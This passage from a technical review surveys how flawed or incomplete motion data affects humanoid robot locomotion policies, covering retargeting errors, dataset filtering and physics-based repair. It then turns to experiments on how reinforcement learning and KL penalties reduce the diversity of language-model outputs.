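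The final system combined skills in ways the clips had not shown. In one example, the character jumped across a gap and caught a ledge. In another, it dropped from one ledge and caught a second on the way down. These motions extend the data, but the recordings already contained jumping and climbing. The route planner also limited height differences to 2.1 meters, slightly more than the largest in the original data. PARC therefore shows that a few examples of a skill can be expanded into broad coverage of it. A dataset with no climbing would be a much harder test, because the tracking policy trains only on motions the generator produces, and the generator would have no example of a hand bearing weight.

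The fourth step may also limit growth, because it keeps only the movements that the tracking policy completes, and these tend to be ones it could already nearly perform. Xu and colleagues report that PARC does not fully prevent unnatural behavior. The whole process took about a month on one graphics processor.

### Stretching five minutes of recordings

Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking*, applied a similar system to the Unitree G1. They started with about five minutes of movement, including one main example for each terrain skill, such as climbing onto a 50-centimeter box. They expanded this to about an hour, with boxes from 35 to 75 centimeters, by changing obstacle heights and correcting the results in simulation. They trained a generator and a tracking policy on this data, then froze the generator and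 trained the tracking policy further on terrain with boxes of up to 85 centimeters.

A simulation experiment then compared two ways of guiding the same tracking policy. One used a fixed recording of the standard obstacle, and the other used the generator to adapt the reference to the terrain.

| Obstacle | Height in the fixed recording | Height in the test | Success with the fixed recording | Success with the generator |
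|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 50 cm | 60 cm | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Box | 50 cm | 70 cm | 60.6% | 96.6% |
| Box | 50 cm | 80 cm | 23.0% | 96.2% |
| Hurdle | 35 cm | 55 cm | 34.8% | 92.0% |
| Stairs | 20 cm | 25 cm | 11.4% | 98.6% |

The fixed recording still worked at 60 centimeters, so a tracking reward leaves some room to adapt. That room is limited, because five extra centimeters per stair nearly eliminated success. The tracking policy was the same with the fixed and adaptive references, so the comparison isolates the benefit of adapting the reference.

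The tallest obstacles were also slightly higher than any in the generator's data, which stopped at 75 centimeters for boxes, 45 for hurdles and 20 for stairs. But the tracking policy had practiced on obstacles of those heights, so the results show that practice with a task reward can make up for a reference that falls a little short. They don't measure how well the whole system handles unfamiliar terrain. Zhang and colleagues saw the policy depart more clearly from its reference on the real robot. When the robot was badly placed for a climb, the policy sometimes overrode the generated movement and walked around the box.

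### Recording the missing terrain

Guo and colleagues built eight kinds of terrain in a studio, including gaps, beams, stairs and slopes. They trained a separate policy on each and recorded 29.6 minutes of the resulting robot movement together with height maps. A generator learned to produce movements suited to a given height map, and an AMP-style discriminator scored the robot's movement given the terrain. Outstretched arms could then count as good style on a beam but not on flat ground.

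All the policies below trained on the same dataset, although the one without a style reward had no use for the movement data:

| Terrain | No style reward | Standard AMP | Full method | Full method, but the discriminator cannot see terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 79.7% | 86.7% | 96.9% | 81.4% |
| Stairs, descending | 85.6% | 82.6% | 93.8% | 82.4% |
| Raised stage | 93.4% | 90.3% | 96.1% | 89.1% |
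| Gap | 93.0% | 93.0% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On descending stairs and the raised stage, standard AMP did slightly worse than training with no style reward, even though its data included those terrains. This is probably because its discriminator mixed all the terrains together and so could reward a flat-ground gait on stairs. Good coverage in the dataset can therefore be wasted if the anchor does not distinguish when each movement is appropriate. Some of the full method's gain, however, comes from a separate penalty for unsafe foot placement. Without that penalty, its success on descending stairs fell from 93.8% to 85.9%.

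A robot does not always need recorded movement to cross difficult ground. The policy without a style reward succeeded at least 79% of the time on each of the seven terrains tested. For these tasks, the recordings mostly improved reliability and made the movement more natural.

Sajelian and colleagues recorded eight people outside the studio, wearing motion-capture suits and camera glasses, as they crossed seven sites, including a field of debris with collapsed buildings and underground pipes. The team also scanned each site in 3D. They then trained a separate simulated G1 policy for each selected movement. The best success rates were 99% on flat ground, 96% on a beam, 90% for stepping onto a box and 72% on stepping stones.

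Sajelian and colleagues also tested whether cheaper video recordings could fill the gap, by adding random errors to the body's position in the reference. Training worked with errors that had a standard deviation of up to about 5 centimeters and failed above 10. Reconstructions from a single camera typically have errors of more than 10 centimeters on rough terrain, so the team concludes that precise foot placement requires scanned terrain. Zhang and colleagues used video for some of their clips, but they placed the obstacles by hand to match the movement and corrected the result in simulation. This is practical for five minutes of data but much less so for a large library.

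Wang and colleagues avoided building terrain at all. People wearing virtual-reality headsets moved through 327 computer-generated scenes, scaled so that each obstacle had the same relative height for the person as for the robot. This produced 1,185 demonstrations and 32 hours of movement, including squeezing through narrow gaps and crawling. The team compared the resulting G1 policy with CAT, an earlier system trained on hand-designed rewards:

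| Obstacle | Policy trained on demonstrations | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Duck under | 84.0% | 99.0% |
| Step over | 92.5% | 100% |
| Squeeze past sideways | 97.7% | 49.8% |
| Crawl under | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Corridor of several obstacles | 70.2% | 42.2% |

The difference in crawling is very large, but it does not isolate the effect of data coverage, because the two systems also differ in their training methods and CAT's rewards were designed for upright movement. The result shows that hand-designed rewards can leave gaps too. The policy trained on demonstrations, however, was worse at ducking and stepping over obstacles. On the real robot, it crawled successfully in three of five trials.

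Motion data recorded with virtual obstacles includes only movements that avoid contact, because people cannot feel the obstacles or lean on them. Such data would not help the humanoid that has to climb a wall with its hands.

### Separating coverage from method

The 2026 systems show that robots can learn movements missing from the usual libraries, but most of these systems add data, a new generator and a new training procedure at the same time. Only AMP's walking and running test removes a whole kind of movement while keeping the rest of the method unchanged, and that test concerns speed on flat ground.

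Guo and colleagues' dataset would suit a stronger test. Researchers could remove the clips for one terrain, such as beams, and still train the robot on beams with the same task reward. Repeating this at several style weights would show whether the anchor penalizes the missing movement too heavily. If a larger task weight did not help, they could start some episodes with the robot already balanced on the beam. Success would then suggest that the robot had failed earlier because it did not find the movement through exploration.

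## Locomotion experiments with flawed movement data

Most references for humanoid robots start as recordings of people, who have different proportions and weight distribution and more flexible joints. Retargeting converts these recordings into joint angles for the robot. Even when the recordings contain exactly the movement a task needs, the conversion can introduce errors such as feet that slide, legs that pass through each other or a body that hovers above the floor.

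### How retargeting introduces errors

The usual procedure has three steps: scaling, inverse kinematics and height correction.

Scaling shrinks the recorded positions to the robot's size. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, present a retargeter called GMR, which computes the target position of each body part *b* as

$$p_b^{target} = \frac{h}{h_{ref}}\left[s_b\,(p_b - p_{pelvis}) + s_{pelvis}\,p_{pelvis}\right]$$

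Here *h* is the person's height, $h_{ref}$ is a standard height, and the designer chooses the scale factors *s*. The first term places the body part relative to the pelvis, and the second places the pelvis in the room. If the two factors differ, the target for a planted foot slides. For example, if a person of standard height walks at 1 meter per second, and the factors are 0.7 for the feet and 0.8 for the pelvis, the target moves forward at 0.1 meters per second.

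Inverse kinematics searches for the joint angles *q* that bring the robot's body parts closest to their targets:

$$\min_q\ \sum_b \left( w^{pos}_b\,\|p_b^{target} - p_b(q)\|^2 + w^{rot}_b\,\|\text{rotation error}_b(q)\|^2 \right), \qquad q_{min} \le q \le q_{max}$$

The solver accounts for joint limits, but nothing prevents two legs from intersecting. Several sets of joint angles may also reach nearly the same targets, so a joint jumps if the solver settles on different sets in consecutive frames.

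GMR then corrects the height by moving the whole clip up or down until the lowest point that any part of the robot reaches is at floor level. If a foot dips 8 centimeters too low in even one frame, the correction raises the entire clip by 8 centimeters, and the robot floats through every other step. Setting the *average* lowest point at floor level avoids this but leaves parts of the robot below the floor in some frames.

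In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) transferred recordings from a public library to a simulated humanoid with 56 controllable joint angles. They described the results as noisy and "dynamically inconsistent" for that body, with visible floating and ground penetration. Their anchor was a discriminator, as in *AMP*. When it compared joint angles and velocities from less than 30 seconds of walking, the humanoid's arms jerked unnaturally. When it compared only a few measurements, such as the body's speed and the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis, the movement looked much better. The comparison is loose because they also changed the policy's own inputs and judged the result by eye. But the clips stayed the same, which suggests that the damage from a flawed reference depends partly on what the anchor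 compares.

### The same movements, retargeted four ways

To isolate the effect of retargeting, Araújo and colleagues took 21 recordings from LaFAN1, between 5 seconds and about 2 minutes long, and converted each for the Unitree G1 in four ways. Three versions came from the open retargeters GMR, PHC and ProtoMotions. The fourth came from Unitree, the robot's maker, which has published its converted data but not its method. The team then trained a separate tracking policy on each version with BeyondMimic, a training method that was developed independently of the retargeters and needs no reward tuning for individual movements.

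A trial succeeded only if the robot reached the end of the clip without straying too far from the reference in height or orientation. On 14 of the 21 movements, all four versions succeeded in more than 98% of trials. The table shows results for the other seven, from 4,096 trials per policy in a simulator that randomly varied the physical conditions.

| Movement | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Unitree |
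|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk 2 | 53.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Turn 1 | 87.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hop | 93.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dance 1 | 0% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Dance 2 | 0.02% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Dance 5 | 100% | 100% | 92.8% | 100% |
| Run, stop and go | 20.5% | 40.3% | 91.2% | 99.8% |

The two failed dances show how much retargeting can matter. Each lasts about two minutes, but PHC's version of another two-minute dance succeeded every time, so length was not the obstacle. Both PHC versions visibly sink into the ground, which no policy can copy. One sinks by 60 centimeters, almost half the height of the G1. A policy that dances correctly on top of the floor may also fail, because straying from the reference height ends the trial. The flawed reference may therefore make success impossible, however good the training is.

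PHC may not account for all of those 60 centimeters. Its height correction left some clips floating by 30 centimeters or more, so Araújo and colleagues replaced it with one based on the average lowest point, which allows ground penetration. PHC and ProtoMotions also required converting the recordings to another format, while GMR did not.

In the ProtoMotions version of the stop-and-go run, the robot's legs pass through each other. GMR's version of Dance 5 contains a ten-second stretch in which the waist angle repeatedly jumps. Success fell to 26% for the run and 51% for the dance in a second simulator, where the policy had to estimate the robot's position from noisy measurements. The team found these flaws by inspecting clips with low scores. It did not repair them and retrain, so the link between each flaw and its failure is plausible but untested.

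Some failures had nothing to do with most of the clip. Every trial began with the robot in its default pose, from which it had to reach the first frame of the reference. The table shows success in the second simulator when the same policies started at different frames:

| Movement | Starting frame | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0 | 14% | 86% | 100% | 47% |
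| Turn 1 | 49 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Walk 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| Walk 2 | 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even policies trained on Unitree's data, the best overall, failed more than half the time on one movement because of its awkward starting pose. An otherwise usable reference can therefore score low because of how it starts.

Success rates also don't capture differences in accuracy. The median position error was 73 millimeters with Unitree's data, 91 with GMR, 102 with ProtoMotions and 112 with PHC. The experiment covers one robot and one source of recordings, and it leaves out nearly all movements in which anything but the feet touches the ground. Within those limits, it shows that policies can succeed despite most retargeting errors, but that a few errors cause them to fail.

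### Filtering a large dataset

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PHUMA*, studied whether flawed data is better than no data for training one policy on thousands of clips. They used Humanoid-X, a collection of 231 hours of movement, much of it from internet videos. Video adds errors before retargeting begins, because software must infer a person's position from the image and often places the body above or below the ground.

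They cut the data into four-second clips and applied four filters:

- The jerk filter removes clips in which the pelvis moves too abruptly.
- The contact filter removes clips in which the feet rarely touch the ground.
- The height filter removes clips in which the pelvis drops below 0.6 meters or rises above 1.5.
- The balance filter removes clips in which the body is too far outside the area its feet support, as when a person sits on a chair that the data leaves out.

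They trained a tracking policy on each filtered set and counted a trial as successful if the tracking error stayed within 15 centimeters, a stricter limit than the usual 50. They tested on clips held out from PHUMA, their final dataset, and on 504 videos they had recorded.

| Filters applied | Hours left | Success on held-out clips | Success on new videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 231 | 50.6% | 39.1% |
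| Jerk | 141 | 83.0% | 77.6% |
| Contact | 123 | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| Height | 136 | 80.6% | 74.0% |
| Balance | 110 | 81.3% | 74.8% |
| All four | 62 | 87.0% | 79.6% |

Discarding almost three quarters of the data raised success from 50.6% to 87.0%. Each of the four filters checks for a different problem, yet any one of them produced most of that gain, perhaps because the worst clips fail several checks at once. The gain may overstate the effect of filtering. The paper describes the unfiltered baseline both as data that the team retargeted like the rest and as Humanoid-X's own robot data, so a difference in retargeting may account for part of the gain. The held-out clips had also passed the same filters, which favors policies trained on filtered data. Comparing the filtered sets with one another is safer, and the smallest set still did best, by 4 to 6 percentage points on the held-out clips.

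PHUMA itself has 73 hours: the filtered clips, retargeted with the team's own method, plus some smaller sources. Lee and colleagues compared it with three other datasets:

| Training data | Hours | Success on held-out clips | Success on new videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaFAN1 | 2.4 | 46.1% | 28.4% |
| AMASS | 20.9 | 76.2% | 70.2% |
| Humanoid-X | 231.4 | 50.6% | 39.1% |
| PHUMA | 73.0 | 92.7% | 82.9% |

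The paper gives two figures for AMASS on the new videos, 78.2% in its main comparison of datasets and 70.2% in two other tables. All three tables give the same scores for the four categories of movement. The average of those scores is about 71% when weighted by the category sizes implied by the paper's other percentages, so 70.2% is almost certainly right.

More data helped or hurt depending on its quality. PHUMA's AMASS clips apparently came from Humanoid-X, so the Humanoid-X policy probably saw the same movements as the AMASS policy, plus about 210 hours of others, yet it did much worse. On this test, the team's improved retargeting raised the AMASS result by 3 points to 79.5%, and the wider coverage from PHUMA's other 52 hours of filtered data added another 13, for 92.7%. LaFAN1 is clean, but its 2.4 hours of data were too little.

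The flaws in Humanoid-X reduced precision more than basic competence. With the usual 50-centimeter limit, the policy trained on it succeeded on 78.4% of held-out clips, compared with 90.2% for AMASS and 97.1% for PHUMA. It did fall more often, in 18.6% of trials on those clips compared with 5.7% for AMASS, and the team considered it too risky to run on a real robot. The other two policies controlled a real G1 through 24 movements, with average joint-position errors of 34 millimeters for PHUMA and 41 for AMASS.

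Another team's measurements support part of this ranking. In *Movens-Zero*, Bu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had one existing tracking policy follow samples from several datasets. The simulated robot fell in 1.1% of PHUMA sequences, 7.1% of AMASS sequences, 46.7% of Humanoid-X sequences and 63.6% of LaFAN1 sequences. The LaFAN1 sequences are full recordings that average several minutes, however, while PHUMA's clips average under four seconds and leave far less time to fall. The test measures how easily a trained policy can follow the data, which is related to but different from the data's value for training.

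### Why studies disagree about GMR

GMR was the best open retargeter in the experiment by Araújo and colleagues, where it exceeded 98% success on 19 of 21 movements. Lee and colleagues trained policies on AMASS with four retargeters and got 61.7% with GMR, against 79.5% with their own method, PhySINK. In *ReActor* (Müller, Serifi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Disney Research, GMR also came last of three on the G1. The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result:

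| | Araújo and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source movements | 21 LaFAN1 recordings | AMASS | AMASS |
| Policies | One per movement | One for the dataset | Trained and tested on the whole dataset |
| Success requires | Finishing the clip near the reference height and orientation | Tracking error within 15 cm | Pelvis within 1 m and 45° of the reference |
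| Success with GMR | Above 98% on 19 of 21 movements | 61.7% | 89.9% |
| Success with the team's own method | The same figure, since GMR is theirs | 79.5% | 97.5% |

The teams seem to have tested different versions of GMR. Müller and colleagues write that it applies no height correction, although the original paper describes one. This fits their measurements, in which the robot sank more than a centimeter into the ground in 53% of frames and floated by only 0.34 centimeters on average. Lee and colleagues found the opposite fault, with no penetration but a floating foot in 85% of the frames where it should have touched the ground. A correction based on the lowest point of a clip would produce this result.

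Body shape may explain more of the disagreement. With AMASS data, GMR estimates a person's height from a single number that describes body shape, then scales everything linearly. Lee and colleagues show that this can make the robot crouch when the performer was short, and lock its knees and lift its feet when the performer was tall. AMASS merges many collections with many performers, so this fault has more chances to appear there than in 21 clips from one source. Training one policy on many clips could add to the problem, because the error changes from clip to clip, while a policy trained on a single clip can adapt to a constant error. None of the teams tested this.

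The tests also favored PhySINK. Lee and colleagues used it to retarget the movements in their new-video test and most of their held-out clips, so a policy trained on PhySINK data had practiced on references with similar quirks. To check this, they retargeted the test movements with GMR and used the 50-centimeter limit. The PhySINK-trained policy still did better on the held-out clips, but by 83.4% to 80.0%, a gap of 3 points instead of 18. Because they changed the limit and the test references together, it's unclear which change narrowed the gap.

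Each of the three teams compared its own method with others, and its own came first, except that Unitree's closed data beat GMR. At most, these results support the conclusion that GMR works well on clean recordings when each movement has its own policy, and that large, varied datasets need something more. Bu and colleagues, who did not develop GMR, use it in roughly this way. They take a first solution from GMR, then adjust the entire clip in a second stage to reduce sliding, restore ground contact and respect the robot's limits.

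### Whether physics can repair a bad reference

A policy can still work when its reference is flawed. It trains in a simulator that enforces gravity, friction and collisions, so it cannot float or pass through the floor even if the reference does. Earlier projects got robots to work with badly flawed references, after much trial and error with rewards and simulator settings. Araújo and colleagues accept that enough of this engineering could remove most of the damage. But they kept the rewards fixed, so their experiment shows what flaws do without tuning and doesn't test how much tuning can fix.

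Müller and colleagues tested another version of the idea by retargeting inside a physics simulator. One policy tries to make the simulated robot follow the human movement, while an outer process adjusts the reference to bring it closer to what the robot does, shifting each body part's target and the height of each clip. The robot's actual movement becomes the new reference, and a second policy trains on it from scratch. The table compares the result with GMR and with OmniRetarget, which corrects height frame by frame. Lima is a custom humanoid 84 centimeters tall.

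| Method | G1 frames with ground penetration | G1 frames with self-penetration | Success on G1 | Success on Lima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMR | 53% | 7% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| OmniRetarget | 0% | 12% | 95.5% | 79.9% |
| ReActor | 0% | 0% | 97.5% | 95.1% |

Physics simulation can evidently repair many references, but this result depends on letting the first policy push on the robot's pelvis with an artificial external force. The policy was penalized for using it. Without this force, it could not follow some of the AMASS clips, such as handstands, because the robot has no hands. A higher penalty made the movement more realistic but caused more failures on difficult clips. The second policy had no such force, so its 97.5% success rate shows that the robot could perform most of the repaired clips.

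Tao, Liu and Ling (2025), in *The Last Mile to Production Readiness*, used a similar approach at the game company Electronic Arts to clean up movement captured from video. Their policy tracks the flawed clip in simulation, but the anchor loosens where the clip is visibly wrong. If the tracking error of a joint is *d* and the body parts in the reference overlap by a depth ρ, the error that counts is

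$$d' = \max(d - 3\rho,\ 0)$$

An overlap of 10 centimeters therefore gives the policy 30 centimeters of slack in the reward and in the rule that ends an episode when the error exceeds a threshold. An ordinary tracking reward would keep pulling the limb back into the torso. The method reduced sliding, separated overlapping limbs and restored the rise and fall of the hips that video software had smoothed away. But it needs a new policy for every clip and assumes that the clip is basically sound. For severely corrupted movement, the team recommends adding a method that fills in the damaged part.

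Bu and colleagues combined repair with rejection on a much larger scale. Their system checks human movement recovered from internet videos for floating, jitter, risk of falling, self-penetration and foot sliding. When a segment fails but a neighboring one is sound, a motion generator replaces the bad segment, and the system checks it again. After retargeting, existing tracking policies try to follow each clip in simulation, and the system keeps the clip only if at least one policy does well enough. This produced 15 million human sequences and 5 million robot sequences. With equal numbers of training examples, full curation raised a score for how well a robot can track the generated movements from 0.41 to 0.72. This comparison controls for quantity better than the filtering test on Humanoid-X does, but it tests all the checks and repairs together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

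Rejecting flawed clips can also remove useful movements. Lee and colleagues point out that discarding whatever an existing policy can't follow may throw out movements that are feasible but unfamiliar. The same concern applies to PARC, which keeps only the generated clips that its tracking policy completes. PHUMA's filters don't use a policy, but their minimum pelvis height of 0.6 meters removes crawling and lying down along with reconstruction errors. Using these filters to clean the reference data for a crawling robot could therefore remove the movements it needs to learn. The dataset also covers only flat ground.

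Sometimes the flaw is a gap in the data. A recording may capture someone climbing stairs but not the stairs themselves, so the retargeted robot walks up through empty air. Müller and colleagues note that the right repair is ambiguous, because the robot could climb a virtual staircase or the software could flatten the movement onto the ground. Physical constraints rule out walking on air, but they don't determine which repair the designer wants.

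### Flaws that block learning and flaws that the policy copies

A large physical impossibility tends to make the policy fail, most clearly in the sunken dances, because the policy cannot copy it and loses reward or ends the episode when it tries. Small impossibilities seem to do much less harm, though they are not always harmless. Lee and colleagues trained policies on the filtered sources with successive versions of their retargeter. The first version left a foot more than a centimeter below the ground in 85% of contact frames, and the resulting success rate was 89.1%. Correcting the joint limits and the penetration raised it to 90.0%, and then removing most of the foot sliding left it at 89.9%. In a separate test that removed one correction at a time from the complete method, dropping the ground contact correction lowered success from 94.6% to 90.5%.

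Flaws that a body *can* reproduce are harder to notice. If retargeting turns a short person's upright stance into a crouch, the robot can copy the crouch, and a tracking policy gets full reward for it. Lee and colleagues also found that basic inverse kinematics produced a gait like walking on a tightrope, which a robot can copy. Policies learn such peculiarities easily. Merel and colleagues trained some on single clips of about ten seconds that showed a drunken walk or an imitation of a chicken, and several captured the style. Those styles were intentional, but accidental ones affect a discriminator or a tracking reward in the same way.

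Simulating physics does not correct a flawed movement that is physically possible. In one of the soccer clips that Tao and colleagues cleaned up, the player's foot never touched the ball. To fix this, the team had to add the ball's path to the simulation and reward the policy for moving the ball along it. The ladder-climbing robot that closes its hand short of the rung would likewise need a simulated rung and a reward for holding it.

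A tool that repairs movement data can also add flaws that a policy can copy. The motion generator in *Movens-Zero* was trained mainly on slow movements. When it replaced part of a fast dance, it sometimes moved the body slowly to the next fixed pose and then paused. This motion was smooth and balanced, but wrong for the dance. Bu and colleagues reduced the problem by holding five more poses fixed in the middle of each repaired segment.

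The success rates in these studies mostly miss such errors because they compare the robot with the retargeted reference, so a policy that perfectly reproduces an unwanted crouch gets a perfect score. Araújo and colleagues asked 20 people which retargeted clips looked closest to the original recordings. The viewers preferred GMR to PHC and ProtoMotions, and slightly preferred Unitree's version to GMR. But they judged the references, not the trained robots, so this comparison does not measure how much of a flaw a policy inherits either.

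## Language-model experiments on diversity

A language model that answers a question identically every time earns full reward if the answer is good, just as a robot that copies an unwanted crouch can still get a perfect tracking score. The sameness matters to a user who asks for ten story ideas and gets one idea in ten wordings, and to anyone who samples many answers to a hard problem hoping that one is right. Most experiments find that training after pretraining reduces variety, but the anchor's role is less clear. It might cause the loss of variety, fail to prevent it, or preserve a loss already present in the reference.

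### Three things to measure

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured diversity both within and across prompts. For *per-input diversity*, they drew 16 responses to the same prompt, scored how much these differed, and averaged the scores over 500 prompts. For *across-input diversity*, they took one response to each prompt and scored how much the responses in this set differed. A model that opens every summary with the same phrase has less across-input diversity, even if each summary fits its source text.

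Three scores measure the diversity of each set of responses. The first counts distinct sequences of one to five tokens and corrects for length. For the second, Sentence-BERT converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and the score is 1 minus the average similarity between the vectors. The third uses a model that classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the score rises with the number of contradictions.

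All three scores can count a wrong answer as variety. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoided this by building problems with several correct solutions and a program that recognizes which solution a response contains. If $q_c$ is the share of correct responses that give solution *c*, their measure is

$$\mathrm{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

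Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is the probability that two correct responses, drawn at random, give different solutions. If correct responses are split evenly among *m* solutions, PCMD is 1 − 1/*m*, so 1/(1 − PCMD) is the effective number of solutions.

Counting the distinct correct solutions in a batch of samples is simpler than computing PCMD, but the count depends on accuracy as well as diversity. Suppose one policy is right 20% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions, while another is always right but gives one solution 90% of the time and a second solution 10% of the time. In eight samples, the first policy produces 1.14 distinct correct solutions on average and the second produces 1.57, even though the first policy's correct answers are more varied. PCMD ranks the two policies correctly, with scores of 0.50 for the first and 0.18 for the second.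 However, PCMD requires at least two correct responses to a prompt, so the averages for two policies can cover different prompts.

### Reinforcement learning from a varied reference

Kirk and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They then trained this SFT model further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model and a KL penalty of β = 0.05 toward the SFT model, and compared the two models. After reinforcement learning, per-input diversity was substantially lower on the token-sequence and Sentence-BERT scores, while across-input diversity was only slightly lower. The contradiction score showed no meaningful difference for either kind of diversity.

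The reward model alone does not explain the loss of across-input diversity. Best-of-16 sampling, which selects responses with the same reward model but leaves the SFT model's weights unchanged, had across-input diversity similar to or higher than the SFT model's on the first two scores. The reinforcement-learning policy lost diversity, but GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred its summaries to the SFT model's, including on news articles, which neither had trained on.

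Kirk and colleagues tested whether the penalty could protect diversity by repeating the training with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Higher penalties lowered per-input diversity, and performance generally fell too. The drop in performance is expected, since a larger β holds the policy closer to the weaker SFT model. But the drop in diversity is unexpected, because the SFT model was more diverse and the optimal policy approaches it as β grows. The training process is therefore a likelier cause than the objective. For example, the penalty was added to the reward as an estimate from samples, so a larger β may have made the updates noisier, though the experiment did not test this.

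### Why the best policy can be narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself often favors a narrow policy, because at common settings the best policy puts most of its probability on a single high-reward region. In apparent contradiction, Juneja and colleagues prove that if the reference gives every response some probability, the best policy under a KL penalty does too. They conclude that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on one or a few kinds of response.

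Their proof starts by splitting the penalty in two:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{ref}(y)$$

Here *H* is the entropy, which is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The other term favors responses that are already likely under the reference. The penalty therefore encourages both variety and imitation, and an uneven reference pulls the policy away from an even spread.

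Take two good answers, A and B, and a reference that gives A 15 times as often as B. The closed-form solution gives these shares:

| Reward of A | Reward of B | β | A's share of the two answers | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Any value above 0 | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| 1.01 | 1 | 0.001 | 99.9997% | 0.0003% |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.001 | 0.07% | 99.93% |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.0037 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.1 | 93.1% | 6.9% |

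The two claims are compatible. Juneja and colleagues prove that neither answer's probability is ever exactly zero, but one answer dominates in every row except the even split. When B's reward is 0.01 lower and β = 0.001, B turns up about once in 330,000 good answers, so a user would almost never see it. The proof therefore doesn't rule out mode collapse in practice.

The table also separates two causes that the phrase "designed to mode collapse", from the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper, combines. When rewards differ slightly and β is small, the reward narrows the policy and the penalty is too weak to prevent it. When rewards are equal, the best policy keeps the reference's 15:1 split between A and B without narrowing it further.

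GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by asking Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. They trained with several values of β and random seeds. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the two numbers, in most cases 1, which the base model already preferred.

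This confirms the collapse but doesn't fully confirm the explanation. When rewards are equal, the best policy never favors the answer that is rarer under the reference, so the objective cannot account for the runs that settled on 2, which point to a problem in training.

### How training narrows without an anchor

Policy-gradient training tends to strengthen whichever correct answer is already most common. Suppose a policy gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.4, and each correct answer beats it by 0.6. By the gradient formula for REINFORCE, one step at a learning rate of 1 raises A's score by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A is then 3.4 times as common as B instead of 3 times, although both earn the same reward.

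The exact gradient vanishes once every answer is correct, but training estimates the gradient from samples, so each update favors whichever correct answer the policy happened to sample. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that for basic policy-gradient training without a KL penalty, the expected distance from an even split among the correct answers never shrinks after that point. The random pushes cancel out on average, but their effects on diversity don't, because a push away from an even split reduces diversity more than an equal push back restores it.

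They also prove that with rewards of 1 and 0 and no penalty, the policy-gradient loss equals the SFT loss on the policy's own correct answers. The result therefore covers a simple form of self-distillation, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own correct answers and can become narrower without any outside data.

The experiment trained a one-layer transformer to find a path between two nodes in a 100-node network. Without a penalty, training accuracy reached 100%, but the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model gave only one path for each pair of nodes. Accuracy on new pairs also declined as diversity fell.

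d'Aliberti and colleagues observed the same narrowing in larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of problem with three reinforcement learning algorithms, and PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the Python problems, the model initially solved 73 of 128 test prompts in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, that number was as low as 22. These runs used no KL penalty, so an anchor isn't necessary for the loss.

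Researchers explain the cause of collapse differently. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute it to maximizing expected reward itself and write that a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure". d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that rewards of 0 and 1 create no preference for a narrow policy, and they attribute the narrowing to how training proceeds. The second account is more precise when correct answers earn equal rewards, because every mixture of those answers has the same expected reward. In both accounts, an anchor has to counteract collapse.

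### What a stronger penalty preserves

In the path-finding experiment, a stronger KL penalty did preserve more diversity, but it lowered training accuracy. The analysis by Wang and colleagues explains the trade-off with a version of the closed-form solution. At a point where training settles, each possible next step *k* either has a probability of zero or satisfies

$$q(k) \propto q_{base}(k)\,e^{p(k)/\lambda}$$

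where *p*(*k*) is the probability that the step belongs to a valid path and λ is the penalty coefficient. Suppose that λ is 0.2, that good steps always lead to a valid path and that bad steps never do. If the base model chooses good steps 20% of the time, the trained policy chooses them 97% of the time. If the base model chooses them 0.5% of the time, the trained policy reaches only 43%. The penalty thus protects the variety of a capable base model and holds back a weak one.

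The best policy under the penalty gives every step some probability if the base model does, but training can also settle at a point where a valid step has zero probability. The policy then never takes that step, so it gets no signal to restore it.

Wang and colleagues varied the penalty but started every run from the same base model, so their experiment doesn't test the effect of the base model's ability. D'Aliberti and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with Dr. GRPO and a KL penalty toward the initial model, using six values of the coefficient β from 0.001 to 0.3, and compared the results with *replay*, which keeps correct solutions found during training and continues to train on them.

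Two of the problem types gave very different results. In PantryPlan, the model chooses ingredients for a snack that must meet nutritional limits, and each test prompt has 18 valid combinations on average. In MathIR, the model solves an equation by choosing algebraic steps from a menu.

| Problem type | Method | PCMD | pass@8 |
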